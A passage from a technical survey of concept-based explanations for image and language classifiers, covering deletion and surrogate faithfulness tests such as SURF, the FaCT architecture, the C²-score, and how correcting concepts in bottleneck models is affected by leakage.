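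Researchers also remove concepts in different places. Some tests change the image. ACE's test paints the concept's pixels grey, HU-MCD's masks them, and the test Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) use in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* fills them in to match their surroundings. CRAFT's test sets the concept's coefficient to zero instead. CDISCO has one test that greys out pixels and another that sets weights inside the network to zero. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) object that each new method has come with its own test, so the published scores are not comparable.

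### What removing a concept means

Even within activation space, there is more than one way to remove a concept. If a necktie and a moustache have the overlapping effects (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), as before, a face with both has h = (1.6, 0.8). Setting the necktie's coefficient to zero leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is the moustache alone. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, instead look for the smallest change that brings the concept's reading v·h to zero. The solution is

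h′ = h − [(v·h)/(v·v)] v

which gives (0, 0.8) and so removes part of the moustache as well. If the class score is the first activation, the necktie's measured effect is 1 with the first method and 1.6 with the second.

Zero may also be the wrong replacement value for a concept. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) repeats its deletion test with three replacements: zeros, equal values for all concepts, and the average over the training data. A ranking that does well with all three is more convincing than one that does well only with zeros.

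The other main objection is that deletion can produce activations unlike those of any real image. A non-linear network may behave unpredictably on them, so a fall in accuracy could mean that the concept was important or only that the activations were unusual. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack that exploits this by changing a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs, which hid the model's reliance on an undesirable feature from explanation methods that use such inputs.

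*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes several attempts to fix tests that delete pixels. ROAR retrains the model on the altered images so that they become familiar, but the retrained model may rely on different features from the original. The work on ROAD showed that the shape of the deleted region can itself reveal the class. ROAD fills in the missing pixels instead of retraining the model. For activations, Fel and colleagues measure how far a reconstruction is from the nearest real activation. On ResNet50, PCA's reconstructions were further away than those of k-means and NMF. PCA can also produce negative values at a layer where real activations are never negative. The same distance measurement could show which deletions to distrust.

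### Why deletion is still useful

Deletion can distinguish concepts the network uses from concepts that merely occur with them. Suppose every bird with black wings in a dataset also has a black tail, and the network's head uses only the wings. The tail then predicts the output as well as the wings do, so a surrogate test can give both concepts a perfect score. If the two concepts have separate directions in the activations, only deleting the wing direction changes the output.

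Deleting along a "wing" vector tests the wrong thing if the vector doesn't represent wings. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* points out that earlier methods intervene inside the model they explain, so the explanation and the test share parameters. The paper therefore regenerates the input without the concept and estimates the causal concept effect, which Goyal and colleagues proposed in 2019. This is the average difference in output between inputs generated with the concept and inputs generated without it. The estimate doesn't rely on a concept vector, but it depends on a generator that changes only the concept.

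### Predicting the output from the concepts

The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues is an early surrogate test. It measures how much of the network's accuracy survives when only the concepts are available:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance)/(accuracy of the network − chance)

As in the training method, weak concept readings are set to zero, a small network rebuilds the activations from the remaining readings, and the original head predicts the label from the rebuilt activations. If the original network's accuracy is 90%, the accuracy from concepts is 74% and chance is 10%, the score is (74 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.8.

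The score applies to a set of concepts because measuring each concept's importance separately can miss how concepts work together. In one of their examples, each concept is present half the time, independently of the others, and the output depends on whether an odd number of them are present. The full set scores 1, but removing any one concept lowers the score to 0 because the rest predict the output no better than chance. They add that a high score for concepts that make no sense to people may mean that the network relies on something hard to explain.

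In a simple case from *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024), with one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, the accuracy term in the score is how often the best guess based on the concept matches the network's prediction. Suppose half of the images have the concept, and the network predicts "yes" for 80% of those and 30% of the others. Guessing "yes" for images with the concept and "no" for the rest matches the network's prediction 75% of the time, so the accuracy term is 75% whether or not the network uses the concept.

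Zhang and colleagues use a more direct test for ICE. They run the head on the factorisation's own reconstruction and check how often the top class stays the same and how much the correct class's score changes. Kumar and Ahuja object to both tests on the same grounds:

- The surrogate should be simple, because it stands for the calculation that a reader has to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. Rebuilding hundreds of activations is not a calculation that anyone does in their head.
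- It should use the whole explanation. Neither test uses the importances, so wrong importances cost nothing.
- It should measure errors on all classes, not only on the predicted or correct one.

*TraNCE* (2025) argues that a valid decomposition of image activations should be non-linear. It finds concepts with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses activations and rebuilds them. It also criticises evaluations that measure only fidelity to the network, and proposes a score that combines fidelity with the coherence of the concepts. A non-linear decomposition may describe the activations better, but it makes the prediction harder to work out from the concepts.

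### Surrogate Faithfulness

Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. It starts from the last layer of a classifier, where the score of class i, or logit, is fᵢ·h plus a constant. Here fᵢ holds the class's weights. Dividing fᵢ by its length gives a vector vᵢ of length 1, so the logit becomes

yᵢ = ‖fᵢ‖ (vᵢ·h)

This already looks like a concept explanation, with a vector vᵢ and an importance ‖fᵢ‖. SURF gives any other explanation the same form. If pᵢₖ is the strength of the kth concept for class i and αᵢₖ is its importance, the predicted logit is

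ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ pᵢₖ

There is nothing to train. Each method supplies the importances and its own way of computing the strengths.

SURF reports two errors. The logit error is the average of |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| over all images and classes. The probability error, which runs from 0 to 1, converts both sets of logits to probabilities, takes half the sum of their absolute differences, and averages it over images. The two complement each other because the size of logits varies between networks, while probabilities mostly reflect the top class.

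Suppose two classes have weights (3, 4) and (4, −3), and an image has h = (1, 2). The logits are 11 and −2. Both weight vectors have length 5, so the concept vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an importance of 5. The projections of h are 2.2 and −0.4, and multiplying them by 5 gives 11 and −2 again, so both errors are zero.

If both importances change to 0.1, the predicted logits become 0.22 and −0.04, and the predicted probability of the first class falls from almost 100% to 56%. The logit error is 6.37 and the probability error is about 0.44. A test that checks only the top class doesn't detect these errors, because the first class still has the highest probability. A test that only rebuilds the activation doesn't detect them either, because 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) − 0.4 × (0.8, −0.6) equals (1, 2) whatever the importances are.

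### Checking the tests with random explanations

No one knows the true faithfulness of an ordinary explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja compared the tests on three explanations whose order from most to least faithful was clear. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and then on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 classes. The first explanation was perfect because it consisted of the last layer's own weights. The second kept those vectors but had random importances, and the third had both random vectors and random importances. The table gives averages over ten runs.

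| Test and measure | Perfect | Random importances | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness surrogate, same top class | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| Completeness surrogate, probability error | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ICE surrogate, same top class | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| ICE surrogate, probability error | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| SURF, same top class | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF, probability error | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

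The completeness surrogate did far better with a random explanation than with a perfect one. Its small network has about a million parameters, apparently enough to make up for meaningless vectors. Its 9% with the perfect explanation is probably due to a training failure, because the readings it received were the correct logits apart from a fixed factor and a constant for each class. The ICE surrogate detected random vectors but not random importances. SURF scored 97.5% with random importances, which is further evidence that agreement on the top class can miss a bad explanation.

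A good test must pass this check, but passing it isn't strong evidence that SURF is a good test. The perfect explanation turns SURF's surrogate into the network's own last layer, so the errors must be zero. The other two surrogates ignore importances by design, so they couldn't have passed the second step. The comparison also left out deletion tests, which Kumar and Ahuja had already rejected.

### Seven methods compared

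The benchmark allowed five concepts per output. The sparse autoencoder, which shares its concepts between classes, learned 505 concepts for the 101 classes and used five at a time. The tasks other than Caltech-101 were predicting attributes of celebrity faces and estimating age from a photograph. In the table, the first three columns of results are for Caltech-101, and the last column gives the average difference in years between the explanation's age estimate and the network's.

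| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Same top class | Attributes matched | Age difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% | 81.9% | 3.67 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% | – | – |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% | 96.6% | – |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% | 76.1% | – |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% | 19.6% | – |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% | 51.0% | – |
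| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% | 50.7% | 32.6 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. On Caltech-101, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO did about as badly as the random explanation, whose errors were 0.883 and 3.17. MCD was the most accurate on the face attributes, with a logit error of 2.83 compared with 3.16 for the autoencoder. ICE and CRAFT could not be used on the age network because it used a vision transformer, whose activations can be negative. Even the best explanation's age estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years, which is large given that the network's own estimates were wrong by 5.1 years on average.

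The sparse autoencoder also had the lowest errors on two other networks trained on Caltech-101. On VGG11 its logit error was 0.47, but its probability error was 0.567 and it matched the network's top class only 62% of the time. Small logit errors can therefore cause large probability errors and change the top class when a network's highest logits are close together.

MCD's result is compatible with the guarantee by Vielhaben and colleagues that the contributions in MCD add up exactly to the logit, because that sum includes the remainder that no concept covers. Kumar and Ahuja set this remainder to zero because it cannot be shown to a user meaningfully. In the earlier example with a wheel and a window, the remainder contributes −1, so without it SURF would predict a logit of 7 instead of 6.

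Adding concepts did not help every method on Caltech-101. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the errors. The autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off, which gives a natural point to stop adding concepts. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few concepts but less faithful with many. Its developers had reported an advantage based on a deletion test. Each MCD concept can contain several vectors, however, so five of them can hold more information than five single directions.

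### How far the benchmark can be trusted

SURF favours some methods because it uses concept importances as weights in a sum. CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices, which measure each concept's share of the variation in the output. Suppose two concepts with strengths of 1 contribute 3 and 1 to a logit of 4. Their Sobol indices are 0.9 and 0.1, so SURF predicts a logit of 1, even though the indices rank the concepts correctly. For MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja set each importance to the product of the class weights and the concept vector, which is the correct weight for the sum. They could reply that users of CRAFT see only the Sobol indices and have no other way to combine the concepts. Still, CRAFT's score partly reflects a mismatch of units, and fitting a single scaling factor for each method would show how much.

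Most of the methods also find vectors separately for each class, which makes the logits harder to predict. CRAFT fits its "rabbit" concepts to pictures that the network labels as rabbits, but SURF also uses them to predict the rabbit logit for a picture of a ship. For any image, 100 of the 101 predicted logits come from vectors fitted to other classes. Kumar and Ahuja give this as one of two main reasons for the large errors. The other is that most methods do not try to reproduce the logits. Explaining why the network chose "rabbit" over "hare" requires accurate logits for both, though someone who only wants to know which parts of a rabbit the network responds to may not care how well the rabbit concepts work on ships.

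SURF also applies only to the last layer. Extending it to earlier layers would require a different surrogate, because the output does not depend linearly on their activations. At the last layer, a faithful explanation is already available, because using each class's weights as its only concept gives zero error. But the concept for "zebra" is then just the direction of "zebra", which explains nothing. Low errors are therefore useful only together with evidence that people understand the concepts, as Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge.

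SURF's restriction to the last layer also weakens the argument against deletion. Because the head is linear, removing part of an activation changes the logits by the same amount whether or not the resulting activation is realistic. Unrealistic activations are mainly a problem at earlier layers, where SURF cannot replace deletion. The ambiguity about how to remove overlapping concepts, however, affects every layer.

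### Faithfulness and readability

Li and colleagues measured how closely faithfulness and readability are related in language models. To measure faithfulness, they change an activation, either by taking a small step along a concept or by removing the concept, and record the effect on the output. For readability, they collect the words that activate a concept most strongly and use vectors from a separate language model to calculate how similar the words' meanings are.

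The measures were first tested for reliability and validity. A reliable measure should give similar results when repeated and on different parts of the data, and four measures fell short of the usual standard. A valid measure of readability should agree with people's judgments. On the words that activate a concept, the best automatic measure had a rank correlation of 0.56 with human ratings, slightly above the 0.54 of a much more expensive method based on GPT-4.

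The main test used neurons and sparse autoencoder concepts from a small language model, Pythia-70M. The faithfulness measures correlated at about 0.5 with each other, but only at 0.0–0.3 with readability. Choosing the most readable concepts therefore does little to select the ones that affect the output. The moderate agreement among the faithfulness measures also suggests that a study's results depend on which one it uses.

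### Building a network whose concepts add up

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, avoid the need for a surrogate by designing the network so that its concept contributions add up exactly to each logit. They use B-cos layers, which Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2022. Such a layer has no constant terms, and for an input x and a weight vector w of length 1 it computes

(w·x) |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

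where B controls how strongly the layer favours inputs that point in the same direction as w. For any one input, the cosine is just a number, so the layer amounts to multiplying x by a matrix that depends on x. A chain of these layers also reduces to a single matrix for each input.

FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder, also without constant terms, into a trained B-cos network. The rest of the network receives only the activations rebuilt from the concepts, so no information can bypass the concepts. Each logit is then a sum with one term per concept. The same calculation traces a concept back to the pixels, or to concepts at an earlier layer. In one picture of a school bus, the concept "yellow" contributed 4.3% of the school bus logit.

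This works at any layer, unlike SURF and the guarantee for MCD. All classes also share the same concepts, which helps explain mistakes. When FaCT labelled a basketball picture "volleyball", concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball logits. CRAFT's explanations of the same two classes contained separate concepts for what looked like the same floor.

Even when concept contributions add up exactly to the output, a concept's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose a B-cos layer has w = (0.6, 0.8) and B = 2, and two concepts supply the entries of x = (3, 4). The output is 5, and the contributions are 1.8 and 3.2. Without the second concept, x = (3, 0), and the output is 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08. Removing the concept therefore lowers the output by 3.92 rather than 3.2, because it also lowers the cosine between x and w from 1 to 0.6.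 Since the cosine depends on the whole input, the contributions computed for one image can't be applied to another.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore ran a deletion test too, on 400 ImageNet pictures. Removing concepts in order of their contributions in FaCT reduced the logits and accuracy faster than following the order given by gradients or Sobol indices, especially at earlier layers. The Sobol indices were at a disadvantage, because with thousands of concepts the researchers could use only 4 of the random designs needed to estimate them, compared with 32 in CRAFT. In the early layers, a few concepts were active in every picture, and deleting them made accuracy drop suddenly. The researchers suspect that these concepts represent the average activation. When they protected them from deletion, FaCT's order still performed better than the others.

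Across three architectures, the new networks' ImageNet accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of that of the original B-cos networks. As with a bottleneck model, though, the explanations apply only to the new networks.

### Measuring whether a concept is consistent

To check that a concept responds to similar things in different pictures, earlier studies compared it with object parts outlined by people. This fails for concepts such as "grass" or "ship mast" that nobody outlined. The C²-score, which Parchami-Araghi and colleagues introduce with FaCT, replaces the outlines with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels:

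1. Use DINOv2 to compute a vector for every pixel of an image.
2. Average these vectors, giving more weight to pixels where the concept's heatmap is stronger.
3. Compute the cosine between the averages for each pair of images, and combine the cosines with more weight on images that activate the concept strongly.
4. Subtract the result for a fictitious concept with random heatmaps.

Subtracting the random concept's score matters because two images of the same class look alike wherever the heatmap falls. The random concept scored 0.0005 across all of ImageNet but an average of 0.40 within single classes. Without the subtraction, class-specific methods such as CRAFT would average 0.40 even with random concepts. But the subtraction also limits a perfectly consistent class-specific concept to about 0.6, while a shared one can reach nearly 1, so comparisons between the two kinds may favour FaCT,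 which uses shared concepts.

FaCT's concepts scored 0.37 on average, compared with 0.09 for the B-cos network's own channels, and were also more consistent than CRAFT's. In a study, 38 volunteers rated how easy concepts were to interpret on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated FaCT's concepts much higher than the channels, but did not rate concepts from other methods. For concepts in later layers, each volunteer's ratings correlated positively with the C²-score, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of the 38.

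Heatmaps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average. Some of the increase may be chance, because the published comparison covers concepts that scored 2.5 or less without a heatmap, and concepts chosen for low ratings tend to score higher when other people rate them. Some concepts remained hard to interpret even though their contributions were exact. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues leave open whether a network without such concepts could be as accurate.

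## Whether correcting concepts improves predictions

If a bird classifier labels white wings as black, correcting that concept should improve the prediction. Koh and colleagues presented such corrections as a main advantage of concept bottleneck models. Whether they work depends on the concept vectors and on how the head learned to use them, and a single experiment rarely tests both.

### How to correct a concept

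In a bottleneck with one score per concept, an intervention has four steps:

1. Run the image through the encoder to get the predicted scores.
2. Ask a person to check some of the concepts.
3. Replace the scores of the checked concepts with the correct values and leave the others as they are.
4. Run the head on the mixture of corrected and predicted scores.

If the scores are probabilities, the correct values are 0 and 1. If the head receives logits, the choice is less obvious, because a probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues use percentiles of the training logits, while Espinosa Zarlenga uses 5 and −5, which correspond to probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%.

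*V-CEM* (De Santis et al., 2025), which comes from a different group than M-CBM, distinguishes replacing a concept's value from replacing its embedding. In a concept embedding model, setting a concept's probability to 1 selects its "on" vector. The network computed that vector from the same image, so it still carries other information about the image. A probabilistic bottleneck instead inserts a learned vector for "present" or "absent", which discards the other information in the original vector.

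A finished network has no separate entry for a concept, so a correction has to change the activation h. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) does this in the same two ways as the deletion tests. One changes the concept's coefficient and rebuilds the activation, which adds the reconstruction error to the edit. The other moves h directly along the concept vector v. If v has length 1, changing the reading from v·h to a target t gives

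h′ = h + (t − v·h)v

Setting the target t to 0 removes the concept. To add it, t could be the average reading among images that show the concept. When concepts overlap and are removed one after another, the second removal may bring back part of the first concept. For example, with the concept vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), removing the first from h = (1.6, 0.8) leaves (0, 0.8). Removing the second then gives (−0.38, 0.29), so the reading on the first vector is no longer zero. Subtracting the projection of h onto the span of the vectors avoids this.

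### Reading an intervention curve

Researchers usually plot task accuracy against the number of corrected concepts. The left end of the curve is the model's accuracy with no corrections, the right end is its accuracy with every concept corrected, and the slope is the accuracy gained from each further correction.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) measured such curves on generated pictures of robots. A known rule divides the robots into two types by their body parts, so the researchers could give the models exactly the concepts the rule uses. The table includes an energy-based model, which scores images, concepts and labels together.

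| Concepts corrected | Standard bottleneck | Concept embedding model | Energy-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.2% | 87.3% |
| Up to 1 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 85.0% |
| Up to 3 | 91.8% | 89.3% | 85.4% |
| All | 92.0% | 89.2% | 91.0% |

The standard bottleneck gets almost all of its improvement from the first correction, which raises its accuracy above an ordinary network's 88%. The energy-based model starts with the highest accuracy but gets worse when the concepts for one body part are corrected, and it improves on its starting accuracy only when all the concepts are corrected.

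The order of corrections also affects the curve. In this experiment, the procedure selected the uncertain concepts most likely to change the prediction, so the first correction helped more than a random one would have. On CUB, researchers usually correct whole groups of mutually exclusive concepts, such as all the wing colours. Curves from studies with different procedures are therefore not directly comparable.

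A model that is more accurate before its concepts are corrected may gain less from the corrections. The robots' knees were too small for the concept detector to recognise, so its guesses about them were no better than chance. When Skirzyński and colleagues made the head ignore knees, accuracy before corrections rose, but correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8.

Most curves also assume the corrections are right. The robot study compared a simulated expert with a language model, each about 80% accurate. The expert's corrections gave the standard bottleneck 42% of the benefit of perfect corrections, compared with 11% for the language model's. The language model was no better than chance on knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

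*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats a steady rise in accuracy as concepts are corrected as a sign of low leakage. Its regularised models improved steadily. Bottlenecks that pass on only zeros and ones started lower and gained little from the first few corrections, but ended high. Corrections can raise average accuracy and still make some predictions wrong. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, raising the scores of all the concepts labelled as present increased accuracy on CUB from 76.5% to 83.2%. This corrected 61% of the wrong predictions but made 10% of the right ones wrong.

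### Filling in the concepts nobody checked

A person who has confirmed a white wing has also provided evidence about the tail. Raman and colleagues use a concept basis to spread this evidence, in a procedure they call basis-aided intervention:

1. Take the true values of the r concepts that a person has checked.
2. For each unchecked concept, find the q checked concepts with the nearest vectors.
3. Set the unchecked concept to the average of their true values.
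4. Run the head on the checked and filled-in values.

In the earlier example of five bird images, the label vectors were (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) for "white wing", (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) for "white tail" and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) for "black tail". If a person confirms only "white wing", it is the nearest checked concept to both tail concepts, so the rule sets both to 1 and marks the bird as having a white tail and a black tail.

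To prevent this, Raman and colleagues also weight by similarity. The final value is

w × (filled-in value) + (1 − w) × (network's prediction)

where w is the average cosine similarity between the unchecked concept and its checked neighbours. The printed formula instead gives the filled-in value a weight of 1 − w and the network's prediction a weight of 1. This must be a misprint, because the accompanying text explains that dissimilar neighbours should count less.

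In the example, w is 0.82 for "white tail" and 0.33 for "black tail". If the network gave each tail a probability of 0.3, the new values are 0.87 and 0.53. The white tail is now more likely, but the probability of a black tail has also risen, even though only one in three white-winged birds has a black tail. Label vectors contain no negative numbers, so their cosines are never negative. The presence of one concept can therefore never lower the probability of another.

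Checking whole groups provides the missing evidence. Suppose the person marks "black wing", which has the vector (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), as absent. "Black wing" is then the nearest checked neighbour of "black tail", so with q = 1 even the basic rule sets "black tail" to 0.

The main experiment used a concept embedding model trained on CUB, whose 112 concepts form 28 groups. Raman and colleagues revealed the true values of 0 to 28 randomly chosen groups, in steps of four, and repeated the test with three random seeds. Using the label basis to fill in the remaining concepts improved accuracy over corrections alone when 20% to 80% of the groups were known. Outside that range, either too few concepts were known to infer the others or few were left to fill in. Using the TCAV basis or the basis of averaged embeddings reduced accuracy by up to 10%. On CUB, the nearest neighbours in those two bases changed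 almost completely from one training run to the next, so the filled-in values came from more or less arbitrary concepts.

The label basis helped more when the model had trained for less time. With the label basis, a model trained for 50 passes through the data did better than one trained for 100 passes without it. The label basis also generally helped on coloured MNIST and dSprites, where the researchers had limited training because fully trained models made no mistakes. Correcting concepts did not raise accuracy on the CheXpert X-rays.

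The comparison between bases keeps the trained network fixed and changes only the list of neighbours, so it isolates the effect of how the basis is built. But the network never uses the basis, and the experiment did not include simpler alternatives, such as a table of co-occurrence rates or a small model trained to predict missing concepts from known ones. The results support using co-occurrence to fill in missing concepts, but not building it into the vectors in the network's activation space.

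### What the two theorems prove

Raman and colleagues support the procedure with two theorems. The first gives the number of images that the label basis needs before all its co-occurrence rates are close to the true ones. For k concepts, a permitted error ε and a permitted failure probability δ, the number of images n must satisfy

n > −[3/(θε²)] ln(1 − (1 − δ)^(1/k²))

where θ is the lowest co-occurrence rate of any pair of concepts. The printed version lacks the minus sign. Because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, the printed condition would hold for a single image. The minus sign follows from the last step of the proof.

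Even the corrected bound is of little use for CUB. With k = 112, δ = 0.05 and ε = θ = 0.1, it requires about 37,000 images, but the experiment had 4,796 for training. If two concepts never occur together, as with mutually exclusive colours, θ is zero and no number of images is enough. The conclusion still holds, because Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives the same guarantee with about 660 images of each concept, whatever the value of θ.

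The second theorem covers the harm done by errors in the rates. Suppose the method predicts an unchecked concept from the checked concept with the highest estimated rate, and each estimate has a Gaussian error with standard deviation ε. Errors can then make a worse neighbour look best. If neighbour j has a true rate that is Δⱼ below the best one, the expected loss is at most

Σⱼ Δⱼ Φ(−Δⱼ/(√2 ε))

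which is the sum of each gap multiplied by the chance that errors hide it. In the printed version, Δⱼ has the opposite sign outside Φ, so a loss that cannot be negative would have to be below a negative number. It also has ε where √2 ε belongs, because it ignores the error in the best neighbour's rate. With true rates of 0.8 and 0.6 and ε = 0.1, the method picks the wrong neighbour 7.9% of the time and loses 0.016 on average. Fixing only the sign would give a bound of 0.005, which is too low.

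Both theorems are about guessing concepts, so they don't guarantee better labels. The second also assumes a single neighbour, whereas the procedure averages several.

### The case against leakage

Correcting concepts improves predictions only if the head responds sensibly to the corrected values, and critics argue that leakage prevents this. Espinosa Zarlenga defines two forms of leakage using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B on average. In these definitions, Cᵢ is the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ is its representation in the network, and Y is the label.

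- Inter-concept leakage means that the representation of one concept contains more information about another concept than the true value does: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).
- Task leakage means that it contains more information about the label than the true value does: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).

Under these definitions, leakage is only the information beyond what a concept's true value contains. If white wings usually come with white tails, the true value of "white wing" already contains information about the tail, so their co-occurrence alone is not leakage.

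Because of leakage, correcting a concept can make a prediction worse, as in the earlier example of two black-winged species. The head distinguished them by their scores for "black wing", 0.95 and 0.99. If a person confirms that the wings are black, both scores become 1 and the difference disappears. The prediction may then be wrong, even though the concept was already right before the correction.

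Skirzyński and colleagues found this effect in models trained on automatically produced concepts. The table shows the accuracy of the standard bottleneck, which is the label-free version in the last two rows.

| Source of concepts | No corrections | All corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Concepts listed from a sample of robots | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
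| Concepts written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |

To find out why corrections reduced accuracy, the researchers rounded each concept score to 0 or 1. This changed none of the model's yes-or-no concept predictions, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had therefore relied on the exact scores, and any intervention destroyed that information. With the first two sources, replacing the scores with true values helped more than rounding them. The architecture was the same in every row, so these results concern the choice and labelling of concepts.

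Leakage can also make corrections useless. If the head relies on extra units or embeddings instead of the named concepts, the intervention curve stays flat. Critics add that nobody can then work out the prediction from the concept scores alone.

### Training with corrected concepts

In a paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this last objection applies equally to a strict bottleneck with an incomplete concept set, like the earlier one that lacked "scales". The concept set for the robots was also incomplete, because it was listed from a sample and left out several types of foot. In the test set, 40% of the robots had feet of these types. With every listed concept corrected, the standard bottleneck was right for 77% of those robots, compared with 92% of the others.

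The alternative is to permit leakage that does not interfere with corrections, which the paper calls benign leakage. Each representation Ĉᵢ must split into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a remainder Rᵢ that it leaves alone. Writing X for the image, R for all the remainders together, and C₋ᵢ and Ĉ₋ᵢ for the true values and representations of every concept except i, there are two conditions:

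- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders contain all the information about the label that is in the image but not in the true concepts.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The information that concept i adds about the label is in the part that a correction changes.

To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. It is the task loss computed after replacing all the concepts with their true values. The lowest value it can reach for given remainders is the uncertainty about the label given C and R, which equals

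H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

where H stands for uncertainty. The network cannot change the first part, so reducing the loss means putting more of the missing information into R. There is no similar proof for localisation. The argument is that reading a concept from the place where the true value appears is the simplest solution, and networks tend to learn simple solutions.

The main test used CUB with only 22 concepts. A hybrid bottleneck with 500 unnamed units, trained with the extra loss, reached 73.3% task accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck, which has very little leakage. The two predicted concepts about equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.939. The hybrid's higher task accuracy comes mainly from its unnamed units, since the extra loss did not noticeably change its accuracy before corrections.

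Without the loss, three models had flat or falling curves as concepts were corrected: the large hybrid, a jointly trained bottleneck with logits, and a concept embedding model without RandInt. With it, all three curves rose. Each comparison uses the same architecture, so the improvement is due to training. On the full set of 112 concepts, all three models responded to corrections even without the loss, although the embedding model did so only slightly.

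Marcou and colleagues' bottleneck with 500 residual units had the same problem when trained without this loss. Its concept scores improved equally with and without the loss, so the difference came from how the head used them. With the loss and all 22 concepts corrected, accuracy passed 90%, above the 84.9% that a linear classifier achieves from the true concepts alone. The head must therefore have combined the corrections with information from the residuals.

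Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 units in an ordinary classifier and trained it with the extra loss, which inserts the true concept values into those units, but never trained the units to predict the concepts. Setting the units to the true values at test time still raised accuracy, even though their own outputs matched the concepts only moderately, with an average AUROC of 0.81. A rise in accuracy after correcting concepts therefore shows that the head can use correct concept values, but not that the network's own concept scores explain its predictions well.

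The paper also compares the heads' weights. On average, 4.3 of the five units with the largest weights for each species were the same in the hybrid and the independent bottleneck. The overlap was 4.5 between two independent bottlenecks with different random seeds, but only 2.0 between the independent bottleneck and a hybrid trained without the extra loss. This is good evidence that the loss leads the head to use the named concepts in much the same way as a model with little leakage.

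The remedy is limited because training cannot restore leaked information that a correction overwrites, as happens when each concept has a single score. On animal photographs with nine concepts, a jointly trained bottleneck with the extra loss was more accurate than the independent one before any corrections, but lost accuracy as corrections began. Leaked information can also be unusable on unfamiliar images. Skirzyński and colleagues fitted a classifier to robots with unfamiliar feet and could read the shape of those feet from a concept embedding model with 99% accuracy. Classifiers fitted to robots with familiar feet were only 30% to 90% accurate, and the model's own head was also trained only on familiar feet.

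### Correcting only some of the concepts

The extra loss covers the case where someone corrects every concept, but in practice people check only a few. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that partial corrections can do any amount of harm, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as desired.

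For example, suppose the label depends only on whether a bird has a white wing. The network's concept value is wrong for a random 10% of images, and an unnamed unit is 1 for those images and 0 for the rest. A head that reverses the concept value whenever the unit is 1 is always right. Both conditions for benign leakage hold. But when a person corrects a wrong value, the unit stays at 1, so the head reverses the correct value. Correcting the concept in every image lowers accuracy from 100% to 90%.

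This refines the earlier argument more than it refutes it, because Espinosa Zarlenga, who also co-wrote the newer paper, had already pointed out that how a model responds to corrections depends on its head as well as its representations.

Verghese and colleagues add a second loss, which penalises any increase in the task loss when one more concept is corrected:

max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it)

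Training randomly samples which concepts have already been corrected and the next concept to correct. The penalty can change the head and the unnamed units but not the concept scores, so training can't reduce the penalty by distorting the concept predictions.

They tested this on CUB with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, training three hybrid models on each set and correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. Without either loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average task loss by 0.020. With the loss for fully corrected concepts, correcting them all lowered the average task loss by 0.002. Even so, in 91.2% of the orders, the task loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. Adding the second loss reduced this share to 51.4%. Task accuracy before corrections was about 78% in all three cases. Corrections generally did more harm when the concept set left out more of the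 information needed to identify the species.

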